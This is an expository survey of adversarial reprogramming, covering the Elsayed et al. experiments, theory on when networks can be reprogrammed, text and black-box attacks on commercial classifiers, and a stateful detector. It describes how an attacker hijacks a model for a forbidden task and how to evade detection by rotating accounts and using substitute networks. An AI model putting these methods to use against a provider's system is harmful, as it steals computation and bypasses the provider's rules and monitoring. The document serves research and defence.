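With θ = 2, both models give "yes" for positive numbers and "no" for negative ones. With θ = −2, the linear model always gives "no", while the network gives "yes" for negative numbers and "no" for positive ones. The program reverses the network's answers by switching its units on and off. When θ is 2, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the output is x + 2. When θ is −2, only the second unit is on, and the output is 2 − x. The program has changed the coefficient of x from 1 to −1 without changing the network.

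The example also resolves an apparent conflict with the linear explanation. The program determines which straight line relates the output to x, but the relationship is linear under either program, so an attack that relies on linearity would work well on small changes to x.

Englert and Lazić use the same mechanism on a larger scale in a proof about two-layer ReLU networks with random weights. For a new two-class task, they sort the units into those that help and those that hurt. They then construct a program that leaves the input to the helpful units unchanged and adds a negative number to the input of the others, which reduces their contribution. The construction requires a network with no more units than inputs.

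In the 2018 experiments, the picture and the program did not overlap. A first-layer unit in an image network usually responds to a patch of only a few pixels, so nearly all of these units receive either the picture or the program, not both. The two can affect each other only in later layers, where units combine information from larger areas.

### Six networks, four tasks

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six ImageNet networks and made a separate program for each network and task. For digits they used MNIST, with the 28 by 28 pixel images in the middle, and for photographs they used CIFAR-10. They also repeated the digit task with the pixels of each image shuffled. These are the accuracies, measured on test images for the last three tasks:

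| Network | Counting | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Shuffled MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% |
| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% |

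The counting scores are the highest, but they are also the weakest evidence. There are only 58,650 ways to place one to ten squares on 16 positions, and the programs for the Inception networks trained on about 20 million random pictures, so almost none of the 100,000 test pictures can have been new. The network may not need to recognise squares either, since total brightness gives the count if all the squares are identical and the background is plain.

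MNIST is a better test because the program wasn't trained on the test digits. The program for Inception V3 scored 97.8% on the training digits and 97.5% on the test digits, so it can't simply have memorised the training digits.

On CIFAR-10, the programs were far more accurate than the 10% expected from guessing but far less accurate than networks trained for the task, which can exceed 95%. Elsayed and colleagues liken the result to that of a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. They couldn't explain why the programs did no better. Programs of this form may have reached their limit, or the optimisation may have failed to find better ones.

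### What the shuffled digits rule out

An obvious explanation for the MNIST results is that a network trained on photographs has learned to detect edges and curves, which also make up digits. Engineers routinely use such shared features in transfer learning, where they adjust some of a trained network's weights, or add a new final layer, to suit another task.

Shuffling the pixels tests that explanation. The shuffle has to be the same for every image, since a new one each time would destroy nearly all the information about the digit. A shuffled "3" looks like scattered dots, without edges or curves, although each pixel still carries the same information about the digit. If the network were using its edge detectors to trace the strokes, accuracy should have collapsed. It stayed at about 97% on all six networks, and on four of them it was slightly higher than for normal digits.

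So a program can work even when the new pictures look nothing like photographs. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that knowledge shared between the two tasks doesn't explain reprogramming. I would limit this conclusion to the digits, because they did not report the same test for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are photographs, so shared features might well help there. The results with shuffled digits also don't show that the network's original training is irrelevant, since most of the untrained networks in the same study did much worse.

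### Small, faint and hidden programs

The programs in these experiments cover almost the whole image in bright patterns that are easy to notice. Elsayed and colleagues tried three ways to make them less conspicuous, all with Inception V3 and MNIST. They used fewer pixels for the program, limited the magnitude of each program value so that the pattern was nearly invisible, and hid both the digit and the program inside a photograph. The network still classified digits in all three cases, but less accurately.

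Zheng and colleagues measured the cost of a smaller program on two other networks:

| Width and height of the program | AlexNet, MNIST | EfficientNet, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels (the whole image) | 90.1% | 90.6% |
| 128 pixels | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| 64 pixels | 76.5% | 70.6% |

The smallest program has about a fifteenth as many pixels as the largest, not counting the space for the digit. Using it lowers accuracy by 14 points on one network and 20 on the other.

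Hiding the digit takes more steps. The attacker shuffles the pixels of the digit and its surroundings, so that the digit no longer has a visible shape, and combines them with the program. Then the attacker multiplies the result by a small number α and adds it to an ordinary ImageNet photograph:

$$X_{adv} = \text{clip}\Big(X_{photo} + \alpha\tanh\big(\text{shuffle}(\tilde X) + W\odot\text{shuffle}(M)\big),\ [0,1]\Big)$$

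Clipping keeps every brightness value within the allowed range, here 0 to 1. If α were 0.05, a pixel with a brightness of 0.6 could end up anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65. The resulting image looks much like the original photograph, but the label the network assigns to it indicates the digit.

This is harder than fooling a classifier with a faint perturbation, because the digit is now faint too. But using the same photograph for every digit made the attack easier, because the program only had to work with one background. Someone who looked through the submitted images would see the same photograph repeatedly.

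### Programs against adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training was the best-known defence in 2018, so Elsayed and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained Inception V3. The reprogrammed model classified MNIST digits with 97.5% accuracy, the same as the ordinary Inception V3, after 100,000 updates to the program instead of 60,000. They concluded that standard defences have little effect on reprogramming and suggested three reasons: the attacker wants the network to perform a new task rather than make a particular mistake, the program can be much larger than the perturbations used in training, and a defence learned on photographs may not work on other kinds of images.

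The result is weaker than it sounds, because this network was probably not robust to ordinary attacks either. For the training method, the paper cites *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which discusses two kinds of adversarially trained Inception V3. One kind was trained on single-step attacks on itself, and the other was also trained on attacks made on separate, fixed networks. Elsayed and colleagues list an ImageNet accuracy of 77.6% for their network, the same figure that *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives for a network trained on single-step attacks. The versions trained with separate networks were between 75.8% and 76.4% accurate, so the single-step kind is the more likely match.

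Such a network still fails against repeated steps towards the least likely label. At a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues showed that its resistance to single steps came from gradient masking. A single-step attack at a budget of 16 caused errors on 26.6% of images, but the error rate rose to 64.8% when the attacker first moved each image slightly in a random direction. The networks trained with the help of others were no better against such attacks when the attacker had their weights. Whichever version Elsayed and colleagues used, their experiment doesn't show how a robust network would respond to a program.

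Later work suggests that robust networks are considerably harder to reprogram. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, took adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench and learned programs for eight new tasks, under the name "visual prompting". They used two label mappings. One pairs the labels at random and keeps them fixed, and the other updates the pairs during training to fit the network's predictions. The table shows the accuracy of reprogrammed ResNet-18 networks on the three tasks for which they also tested ordinary networks:

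| New task | Label mapping | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Random | 47.1% | 12.4% |
| Traffic signs | Updated | 52.9% | 17.5% |
| Flowers | Random | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Flowers | Updated | 29.0% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Updated | 25.1% | 11.6% |

A vision transformer showed the same pattern, with accuracy on traffic signs falling from 58.2% to 19.4% under the random mapping. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), states that the robust ResNets all came from one research group, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of training methods.

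The robust networks could still be reprogrammed. On satellite images with ten types of land use, the robust ResNet-18 reached 50.7% accuracy with the random mapping and 59.2% with the updated one, where guessing would give about 10%. None of the eight tasks was MNIST, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 97.5% from 2018. Part of the drop may also come from the generally lower accuracy of robust networks rather than from resistance to programs.

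The programs for ordinary networks resembled random noise, while those for robust networks contained recognisable shapes and textures. Li and colleagues connect this with the input gradients of robust networks, which tend to follow features that people can see. An attacker may therefore have fewer patterns to use against a robust network, though the study didn't test this directly.

### How a program differs from a universal perturbation

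An adversarial program and a universal perturbation are both single patterns that the attacker computes once and adds to every input. Zheng and colleagues treat the program as a universal perturbation with a very large budget. The objectives differ in one place. A universal perturbation v aimed at a label t minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i+v,\ t)$$

while a program minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\tilde X_i+P,\ h_g(y_i)\big)$$

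leaving aside the penalty on W. The target t is the same for every image, but h_g(y_i) depends on the picture. The universal perturbation succeeds by making the network ignore what is in the image. A program that did this would fail. If a pattern made the network answer "toaster" to everything, it would be a perfect targeted attack, but as a digit reader with "toaster" standing for one of ten equally common digits, it would be right 10% of the time.

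For the same reason, the linear argument applies to attacks that push all inputs towards a single label, but not to reprogramming. An attacker can push a linear model towards one label just by shifting its scores by a constant. Reprogramming requires ten different answers that depend on the picture in a new way, so the attacker has to change how the network processes the picture.

In return, the attacker can make much larger changes. A program value can move a pixel from mid-grey to black or white, about 127 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. The result doesn't have to resemble an original photograph unless the attacker wants to hide the program.

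### The harms its inventors proposed

Elsayed and colleagues suggested several ways someone might misuse reprogramming but reported no cases of such misuse.

The most direct risk is theft of computation. A company might offer a free photo service that runs an image classifier on its own computers. An attacker could design a program that makes this classifier solve captchas, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, with the company paying for most of the computing. The attacker could then use the answers to open accounts for sending spam.

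They considered it more serious that an attacker could use a provider's system for a task the provider forbids. Providers of machine-learning services often set ethical rules for their customers, and an attacker could break these rules with a reprogrammed classifier that appears to do its normal work. The paper also mentions that an attacker could turn digital assistants into spies or spam bots.

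These proposals go well beyond the experiments, which all used image classifiers whose weights the researchers had. Whether a real attacker would gain anything is a separate question. The most ambitious proposal concerns recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep an internal memory. Some of these networks can in theory carry out any computation. An attacker would need inputs that trigger a few basic operations, such as adding one to a counter, subtracting one, and moving to a different part of the input when the counter reaches zero. The attacker could then chain these operations together to run any program.

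Computer security has older examples of the same idea. In parasitic computing, one machine uses the rules of network communication to make others solve parts of a problem without their owners' knowledge. A "weird machine" is a program that runs arbitrary code when an attacker gives it carefully designed input. Elsayed and colleagues compare reprogramming to both but note that the attacker controls only what the neural network computes and gains no access to the computer it runs on.

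## When a network can be reprogrammed, 2021 to 2026

Elsayed and colleagues also attacked untrained versions of the same six architectures, whose weights were random. They searched for programs that would make these networks read MNIST digits, a task where guessing is about 10% accurate. Programs for the trained versions had been 95% to 97.5% accurate. On the untrained versions, accuracy was 93% for the ResNet with 50 layers, 45% for Inception V3, and between 10% and 19% for the other four. The ResNet with 152 layers, which has the same basic design as the 50-layer one, reached only 10%.

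The researchers concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming. They also offered a more mundane explanation, that random weights may be badly scaled. They could not tell whether the other five networks had no good programs or the search had failed to find them.

### Gradient alignment

Zheng and colleagues took the linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method and applied it to many pictures at once. For a program P,

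$$L(P)\approx L(0)+P\cdot\bar g,\qquad \bar g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

L(0) is the average loss without a program, and gᵢ is the input gradient for picture i, set to zero where the picture itself goes. If program values must stay between −1 and 1, the best program is −sign(ḡ), by the same reasoning as for a single image. The loss then falls by the sum of the absolute values in ḡ, written ‖ḡ‖₁. The fall is large if the program covers many pixels and the pictures' gradients don't cancel out. A ratio, the gradient alignment, measures how much of them survives the averaging:

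$$r=\frac{\|\bar g\|_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|g_i\|_1}$$

With two pictures and a program of two pixels, it works like this:

| Gradient of picture 1 | Gradient of picture 2 | Average | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Gradients at right angles do not guarantee that r = 1. The gradients in the third row are at right angles, and r is only 0.5. Zheng and colleagues use an example like the one in the second row to argue that right angles are enough, and that high-dimensional inputs therefore raise alignment. But r falls when a pixel should be brighter for one picture and darker for another. If the gradients were unrelated random numbers at every pixel, r would be about 1/√n for n pictures, or 0.14 for 50 pictures and 0.014 for 5,000, regardless of the number of pixels.

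They tested the measure on 14 combinations of network, original training and new task, using 5,000 pictures to make each program. The table gives half of them, with r before and after the search for a program:

| Original training | New task | Network | r before | r after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 18.4% | 21.1% | 98.1% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 29.0% | 18.8% | 90.1% |
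| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 13.6% | 11.3% | 46.0% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | CWNet | 16.4% | 13.6% | 45.3% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | CWNet | 92.8% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| None | MNIST | AlexNet | 5.0% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| None | MNIST | EfficientNet | 4.0% | 3.4% | 11.8% |

CWNet is a small network trained to recognize handwritten Chinese digits. The researchers expected it to be easy to reprogram for Arabic digits, but its accuracy was only 19%. ImageNet networks, which had not been trained on handwriting, did far better, so similarity between the two tasks evidently didn't help.

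Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the network has learned a complicated function and the new task is simple. The results for AlexNet fit this idea, since it classified 90% of MNIST digits correctly after training on ImageNet but only 22% after training on Chinese digits, hardly more than with random weights. However, the ImageNet version also had 1,000 labels while the other had only ten, and Zheng and colleagues say they don't know how much the number of labels matters.

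Alignment after the search had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy across the 14 combinations. Alignment before the search was not significantly correlated with accuracy, mainly because of two networks trained on Chinese digits, whose alignment (r) fell from above 92% to about 5% during the search.

A linear model shows how r can start so high even when reprogramming fails. Suppose the model labels every picture "1" with near certainty, and each of its ten labels depends on a separate pixel of the program. For pictures of any other digit, the loss falls if the pixel for "1" gets darker and the pixel for the correct digit gets brighter. No pixel has gradients of opposite sign from different pictures, so r is 100%. Once the program has made the ten scores equal, the gradients at each pixel add up to zero and r is 0, but the model is still right only 10% of the time. The networks trained on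 Chinese digits may have gone through something similar, since most networks gave nearly all pictures one of a few labels before the search.

Englert and Lazić object that the correlation with r after the search is unsurprising and hard to use to predict success. By the time an attacker can measure r, they have already made the program and can simply test it. A perfectly optimised program could also have a very low r, because at an exact minimum of the loss, ḡ is zero for every program value that hasn't reached its limit of −1 or 1. A high r may partly reflect pixels stuck at their limits or a search that stopped early.

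### A program that switches neurons off

Englert and Lazić asked whether good programs for random networks exist at all, leaving aside how to find them. They studied networks with d inputs, one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons, and a single output:

$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)$$

The entries of each wⱼ are random numbers with variance 1/d, and each aⱼ is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The network classifies x as positive if N(x) is above zero and negative if N(x) is below zero.

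The new task is artificial and inspired by MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits. It uses a direction φ with d entries, each 1/√d or −1/√d. Positive examples start as ρφ and negative examples as −ρφ, where ρ sets the overall size. Each entry then changes sign with probability ½ − τ. No entries flip at τ = 0.5 and about 40% flip at τ = 0.1, so 1/τ measures the task's difficulty.

A neuron is helpful if aⱼ(wⱼ · φ) is positive, which means that its response to φ or −φ pushes the output towards the correct answer. In a random network about half the neurons are helpful. If m of them are unhelpful, the program P has to satisfy

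$$w_j\cdot P=\begin{cases}0 & \text{for helpful neurons}\\ -\sqrt{d/m} & \text{for unhelpful neurons}\end{cases}$$

This gives one equation per neuron and one unknown per input, which is why the construction needs at least as many inputs as neurons.

Three neurons are enough to see it work. Let φ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, with ρ = 1 and no flipped entries, so every entry of an example is 0.58 or −0.58. The output weights also have size 0.58. The table shows what each neuron adds to the output for the two classes:

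| Neuron's weights | Output weight | Helpful? | Positive class, no program | Negative class, no program | Positive class, with program | Negative class, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | Yes | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0, −1, 0) | −0.58 | Yes | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.58 | No | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Without a program, the third neuron cancels the first one, and the positive class scores 0. Here d = 3 and m = 1, so the program has to lower the third neuron's input by √3. The program (0, 0, −1.73) does this without affecting the other two neurons. The third neuron's input for the positive class drops from 0.58 to −1.15, which ReLU turns into zero, and the two classes now score 0.33 and −0.33.

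Such a small network can't cope with noise. If the first entry of a positive example flips, its score falls back to 0. With many neurons, these errors largely average out, and the theorem states how many are enough. Let k grow in proportion to $d^{\alpha}$, ρ no faster than $d^{\beta}$, and 1/τ no faster than $d^{\gamma}$, with k ≤ d and a task that gets harder as d grows. The expected accuracy of the reprogrammed network comes arbitrarily close to 100% for large enough d if

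$$\beta<1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\gamma<\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The condition on γ requires difficulty to grow more slowly than √k. The useful signal from k neurons grows in proportion to kτ, while their random errors add up to only about √k, so the signal exceeds the errors when τ√k is large. The condition on β requires ρ to grow more slowly than d/√k. An example typically changes a neuron's input by about ρ/√d, and the program lowers the input of each unhelpful neuron by at least √(d/k). If the examples are too large, they switch some of those neurons back on. A wider network can therefore handle harder tasks, but only with smaller inputs.

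The theorem guarantees little for networks of ordinary size. With the constants in its proof, a guarantee of about 88% accuracy requires more than 11,000 neurons even if no entry flips. At τ = 0.1 it requires some 280,000, more than the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet picture. Smaller networks may well have good programs that the proof doesn't cover. When the network is much narrower than its input, the program's values have a typical size of about 1, so the program isn't faint.

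### Training that rules a program out

The same paper proves that training can have the opposite effect. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks and two-class data in which any two examples of the same class have a positive dot product and any two of different classes have a dot product of zero or less. Photographs rarely meet this condition. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, for instance, a bright picture of a cat and a dark one can easily have a negative dot product.

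If training on such data continues indefinitely in very small steps, every neuron settles into one of two directions or dies out. Up to its overall scale, the network becomes

$$N(x)=\text{ReLU}(v_+\cdot x)-\text{ReLU}(v_-\cdot x)$$

Here v₊ is the shortest vector whose dot product with every positive training example is at least 1, and v₋ is the same for the negative examples.

Suppose the training data consist of one positive example, (1, 0), and one negative example, (0, 1), and the trained network is ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). An attacker wants to add one program, (P₁, P₂), to every input so that the network classifies (−1, 1) as positive and (1, −1) as negative. The first classification requires P₁ − 1 > P₂ + 1, so P₁ − P₂ must be above 2. The second requires P₁ + 1 < P₂ − 1, so P₁ − P₂ must be below −2, and no program can meet both conditions.

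Englert and Lazić prove a general version for the noisy task. If φ points away from v₊ − v₋, so that the cosine of the angle between them is negative, then for every program

$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac12+\frac12\,e^{-2d\tau^2\cos^2\angle(v_+-v_-,\,\varphi)}$$

With 10,000 inputs, τ = 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2, the limit is 50.02%, which is as good as guessing.

An attacker who knows the task can avoid this bound by choosing a label mapping to fit the task. In the example with two inputs, swapping the two labels solves the task without any program. The theorem shows only that no mapping chosen in advance suits every task.

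The network is also limited because it computes only two numbers from a picture, v₊ · x and v₋ · x. If the classes of a noisy new task barely differ in either number, the network can do little better than guess under any mapping. A random network of the same size computes k different numbers, so a program has many more that it can use to separate the classes.

This resembles what happened to AlexNet and CWNet after training on Chinese digits, though those networks were deeper and their training was much shorter. Englert and Lazić suggest that long training might serve as a defence, but leave testing this to others.

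### Untrained networks with a better start

They did run experiments on random networks, which are directly relevant to the 2018 puzzle. All six of their architectures use batch normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a convenient range. During training, each layer records the mean and variance of its inputs, then subtracts the mean and rescales by the variance. In an untrained network, the recorded mean and variance are normally set to 0 and 1, so the layer does nothing.

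Englert and Lazić fed 50 pictures of random noise through each untrained network, let the layers record the means and variances, and then froze everything. The weights stayed random. They combined digits with programs in two ways. One was the 2018 layout, with the digit in the middle. The other enlarged the digit to the size of the program and blended the two, with a weight of about 5% for the digit and 95% for the program. The table compares the four architectures that both studies used:

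| Network | Trained, 2018 | Untrained, 2018 | Untrained, 2022, digit in the middle | Untrained, 2022, digit blended in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 81.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 95.0% | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 96.6% | 17.6% | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 95.3% | 10.3% | 38.2% | 72.0% |

The 2022 figures are averages over five random networks. The figures for the digit in the middle come from the best of nine digit sizes, so they are slightly inflated. With blending, an untrained EfficientNet reached 91.8%, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reached at most 11.8%.

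Accuracy depended heavily on the digit's weight in the blend. At about 0.1%, the networks did hardly better than guessing, and most also got worse when the digit made up nearly half the blend. EfficientNet was the exception and did best there, at 95.1%. Scores were lower on harder tasks. At the 5% setting, the six networks correctly classified 70% to 77% of clothing pictures and 43% to 76% of handwritten Japanese characters.

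These results support the guess of Elsayed and colleagues that their random networks were badly scaled, but they don't prove it, because Englert and Lazić report no comparison with the default settings of 0 and 1 and also used a different search procedure. Blending can't fully explain the improvement, because three of the four networks in the table improved even with the digit in the middle.

The 93% for the untrained 50-layer ResNet remains unexplained. It is higher than both later averages for that architecture. Luck may have contributed, because in some settings in 2022 the search found a good program for some of the five random networks and nothing useful for the rest.

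The 2018 claim that the original task is important should now be read more narrowly. An attacker can make a network read digits even if it hasn't learned any task, although training on ImageNet still seems to help. With the digit in the middle, the untrained networks of 2022 were between 16 and 57 points less accurate than the trained ones of 2018. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) still states the older view that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks.

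Englert and Lazić point out that the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues can't fully explain why networks are vulnerable to reprogramming, because a random network has learned no patterns from data.

### Predicting the error on a new task

*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 bound by Yang and colleagues on the error of a reprogrammed network. The error on the new task is at most the network's error on its original task plus the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of data. This distance measures how far one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. The bound guarantees a good result when the distance is small, but a large distance doesn't imply a bad one. Chung and colleagues consider the bound's approximations too rough to explain how reprogramming works.

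Their own analysis looks at the trainable parts, which are a change to the input and a new output layer. For two pictures x and x′, the neural tangent kernel is the dot product of the gradients of the output with respect to the trainable numbers:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

If K is large, any adjustment that changes the score of one picture also changes the score of the other. In very wide networks these gradients hardly change during training, so the values of K for all pairs of training pictures determine the result. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of this table of values, σ the strength of a penalty on large adjustments, and Y the list of N correct answers. The average squared error on the training pictures is then at most

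$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+\lambda}\cdot\frac{\|Y\|_2^2}{N}$$

Suppose there are two pictures, K is 1 for each picture with itself, and σ is 0.1. If K between the two pictures is 0, then λ is 1 and the first factor is 0.09. If K between them is 0.9, λ falls to 0.1 and the factor rises to 0.5. In the second case, any adjustment moves both scores almost equally, which is a problem if the pictures have different answers. The loss gradients of two such pictures would point in nearly opposite directions, so the same conflict would show up in gradient alignment.

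Chung and colleagues also give a lower bound, but its formula is missing a square. For one picture whose answer is 1, with λ = σ = 1, their formula for the error gives 0.25, which is below the stated minimum of 0.5. The upper bound is correct under their assumptions but too loose to be useful for the 2018 digit programs. The 60,000 training digits have ten scores each, so there are 600,000 numbers to fit, but the program for Inception V3 has only 265,851 adjustable values. Some eigenvalues must therefore be zero, which makes the bound no better than the error of a model that always outputs zero.

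Under further assumptions, they relate λ for the new task to the corresponding eigenvalue for the original network, and use this to explain why better source networks usually adapt better. Their trainable output layer could learn to swap two labels. The fixed mapping in the theorem that training can make reprogramming fail can't do this, which may be why the two results seem to conflict.

The label mapping's practical importance seems to depend on the task. Zheng and colleagues estimated that using a network's initial predictions to choose the mapping would help with at most three of the ten digits in the cases where reprogramming failed, because those predictions included so few labels. They also cite earlier gains of less than five percentage points. But in the visual-prompting experiments of 2025, updating the mapping more than doubled an ordinary network's accuracy in classifying flowers.

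Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, list the theoretical foundations of reprogramming among the open questions. They attribute reprogramming to the same sensitivity to inputs that makes adversarial examples possible. The lower scores of adversarially trained networks in the 2025 experiments fit this view. But sensitivity alone can't be enough, because linear classifiers can be extremely sensitive to small perturbations and still can't be reprogrammed.

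## Reprogramming as an attack and as a tool, 2018 to 2026

The first adversarial programs were patterns of pixels, and making one required the network's weights. Researchers have since extended the method to text and sound, and have made programs for commercial services using only the services' outputs. Many no longer treat it as an attack. With the owner's permission, the same technique adapts a network to a new task without changing its weights, and researchers then usually call it model reprogramming.

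### Replacing words instead of adding pixels

A text classifier reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or single letters from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't add a numerical pattern to the input as with pixels. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues therefore replaced tokens. In one experiment, they took a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need and made it name the language a surname comes from. The program turns each letter of the surname into a word from the question vocabulary, and a label mapping converts the network's answer into a language, for example "entity" into "Korean".

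To choose a word, the program looks at the letter, the two letters before it and the two after it. It holds a table θ of learned scores and adds up the scores for these five letters:

$$h_i=\sum_{j=0}^{4}\theta[j,\,t_{i+2-j}],\qquad \pi_i=\text{softmax}(h_i)$$

Here tᵢ is the letter in position i, hᵢ contains one score for every word in the question vocabulary, and πᵢ gives the probability of picking each word. Programs that used only the letter itself were much less accurate. A full translation network would be more powerful, but an attacker who can train one could just as well train a classifier for the new task.

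Picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so no gradient passes through it. With white-box access, the attacker gives the network a blend of words during training, such as 70% "who" and 30% "city", and gradually sharpens the blend until it is nearly a single word. An attacker who sees only the network's labels can use rewards. The program picks a sequence of words s and receives a reward r of 1 if the translated label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The attacker then moves θ in the direction

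$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(s_i)\Big]$$

which makes rewarded choices more likely and punished ones less likely.

The table shows five of the 15 combinations they tested. LSTMs process a text in order, bidirectional LSTMs process it in both directions, and convolutional networks detect short patterns. The last column gives the accuracy of a one-layer network that also processes five tokens at a time but was trained directly on the new task.

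| Network and original task | New task | White-box | Labels only | Untrained network, white-box | One-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, questions | Surnames (5 languages) | 97.0% | 81.0% | 44.3% | 71.5% |
| Convolutional, questions | Surnames (5 languages) | 99.2% | 88.9% | 93.1% | 71.5% |
| LSTM, surnames | Questions (6 types) | 95.2% | 68.6% | 28.2% | 83.8% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, surnames | Questions (6 types) | 97.2% | 95.0% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
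| Bidirectional LSTM, film reviews | Arabic tweets (2 moods) | 86.8% | 83.3% | 84.0% | 74.8% |

White-box programs were nearly as accurate as networks trained for the task, which reached 99.9% on surnames, 98.3% on questions and 88.8% on tweets. Training by reward was less reliable and needed careful tuning.

Neekhara and colleagues conclude that the programs exploit what the network has learned. The results for the LSTMs support this, but an untrained convolutional network reached 93.1% on surnames, far above the one-layer network. Extra layers with random weights can evidently help a program greatly. The program also does some of the sorting itself, since it tends to write "who" when a surname should produce the label "human". It has enough parameters to learn many such substitutions. The table for surnames holds 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 scores, and the white-box table for Arabic tweets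 holds almost 48 million, learned from 1,600 tweets.

### Reprogramming a service from its answers

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, reprogrammed image classifiers that return probabilities but hide their weights. They kept the 2018 form of program, with its adjustable numbers W, and estimated the gradient from queries. The attacker shifts all the values in W slightly in a random direction U, measures how the loss L changes, and averages the results over q directions:

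$$\bar g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} d\,\frac{L(W+\beta U_j)-L(W)}{\beta}\,U_j$$

Here d is the number of values in W, β is the size of the shift, and each U has length 1.

Suppose W has two values and the true gradient is (3, 1). The loss rises at a rate of 2.6 along U = (0.6, 0.8), so the estimate is 2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). The rate along (0.8, −0.6) is 1.8, so the estimate is (2.88, −2.16). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), the true gradient. The match is exact because there are as many directions as values and the directions are at right angles. A real program has more than 100,000 values and the attacker tries only a few dozen directions, so each estimate is very rough, but many rough steps still lower the loss.

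They also mapped a group of labels to each new answer. If tench, goldfish and hammerhead stand for "autism", the score for "autism" is the average of their three probabilities. On their tasks, this was more accurate than using a single label. They chose the labels by checking which ones the network gave to the new images before reprogramming.

The new tasks were medical, because labelled medical images are scarce. Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed three ImageNet networks to detect autism from maps of correlations between brain regions, grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, and tell seven kinds of skin lesion apart. They report that reprogramming was significantly more accurate than fine-tuning, which continues training the network's own weights on the new images. A shortage of data probably affects fine-tuning more because it adjusts millions of weights. Black-box programs did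 nearly as well as white-box ones. When *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* repeated the eye and skin tasks, black-box programs were between 0.3 and 5.8 percentage points less accurate than white-box ones, with the largest gaps where training images were fewest.

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights but no queries, whereas black-box reprogramming requires q + 1 queries per image at each step. With q = 55, ten passes over 3,000 images require 1.68 million queries. Tsai and colleagues nevertheless spent less than $24 in total to reprogram two commercial services, Clarifai and Microsoft Custom Vision, for the autism task.

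### Detecting the attack from past queries

Most of these queries are nearly identical, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* uses this similarity to catch attackers. The service stores each account's queries, and a second network converts every image into 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored ones. If their average distance from the new query is below a threshold, the service blocks the account. The researchers set the threshold so that ordinary ImageNet photographs would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time.

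In the tests, the attacker could continue with a new account after each alarm. An alarm requires at least 51 queries, which limits how many alarms can occur. The detection rate, the number of alarms as a share of that maximum, was between 83% and 97% in eight tests. In an attack on AlexNet for the skin task, 51,480 queries caused 980 alarms, so an account lasted about 53 queries on average.

An attacker can reduce the number of accounts needed by first making the program on a substitute network and using queries only to refine it. Starting from a program made for ResNet-50, the attack on AlexNet took 4,680 queries and caused 78 alarms. The program's accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 79.7% without the substitute. Detection rates in such attacks ranged from 68% to 89%. The attacker still needs dozens of accounts, but far fewer than 980.

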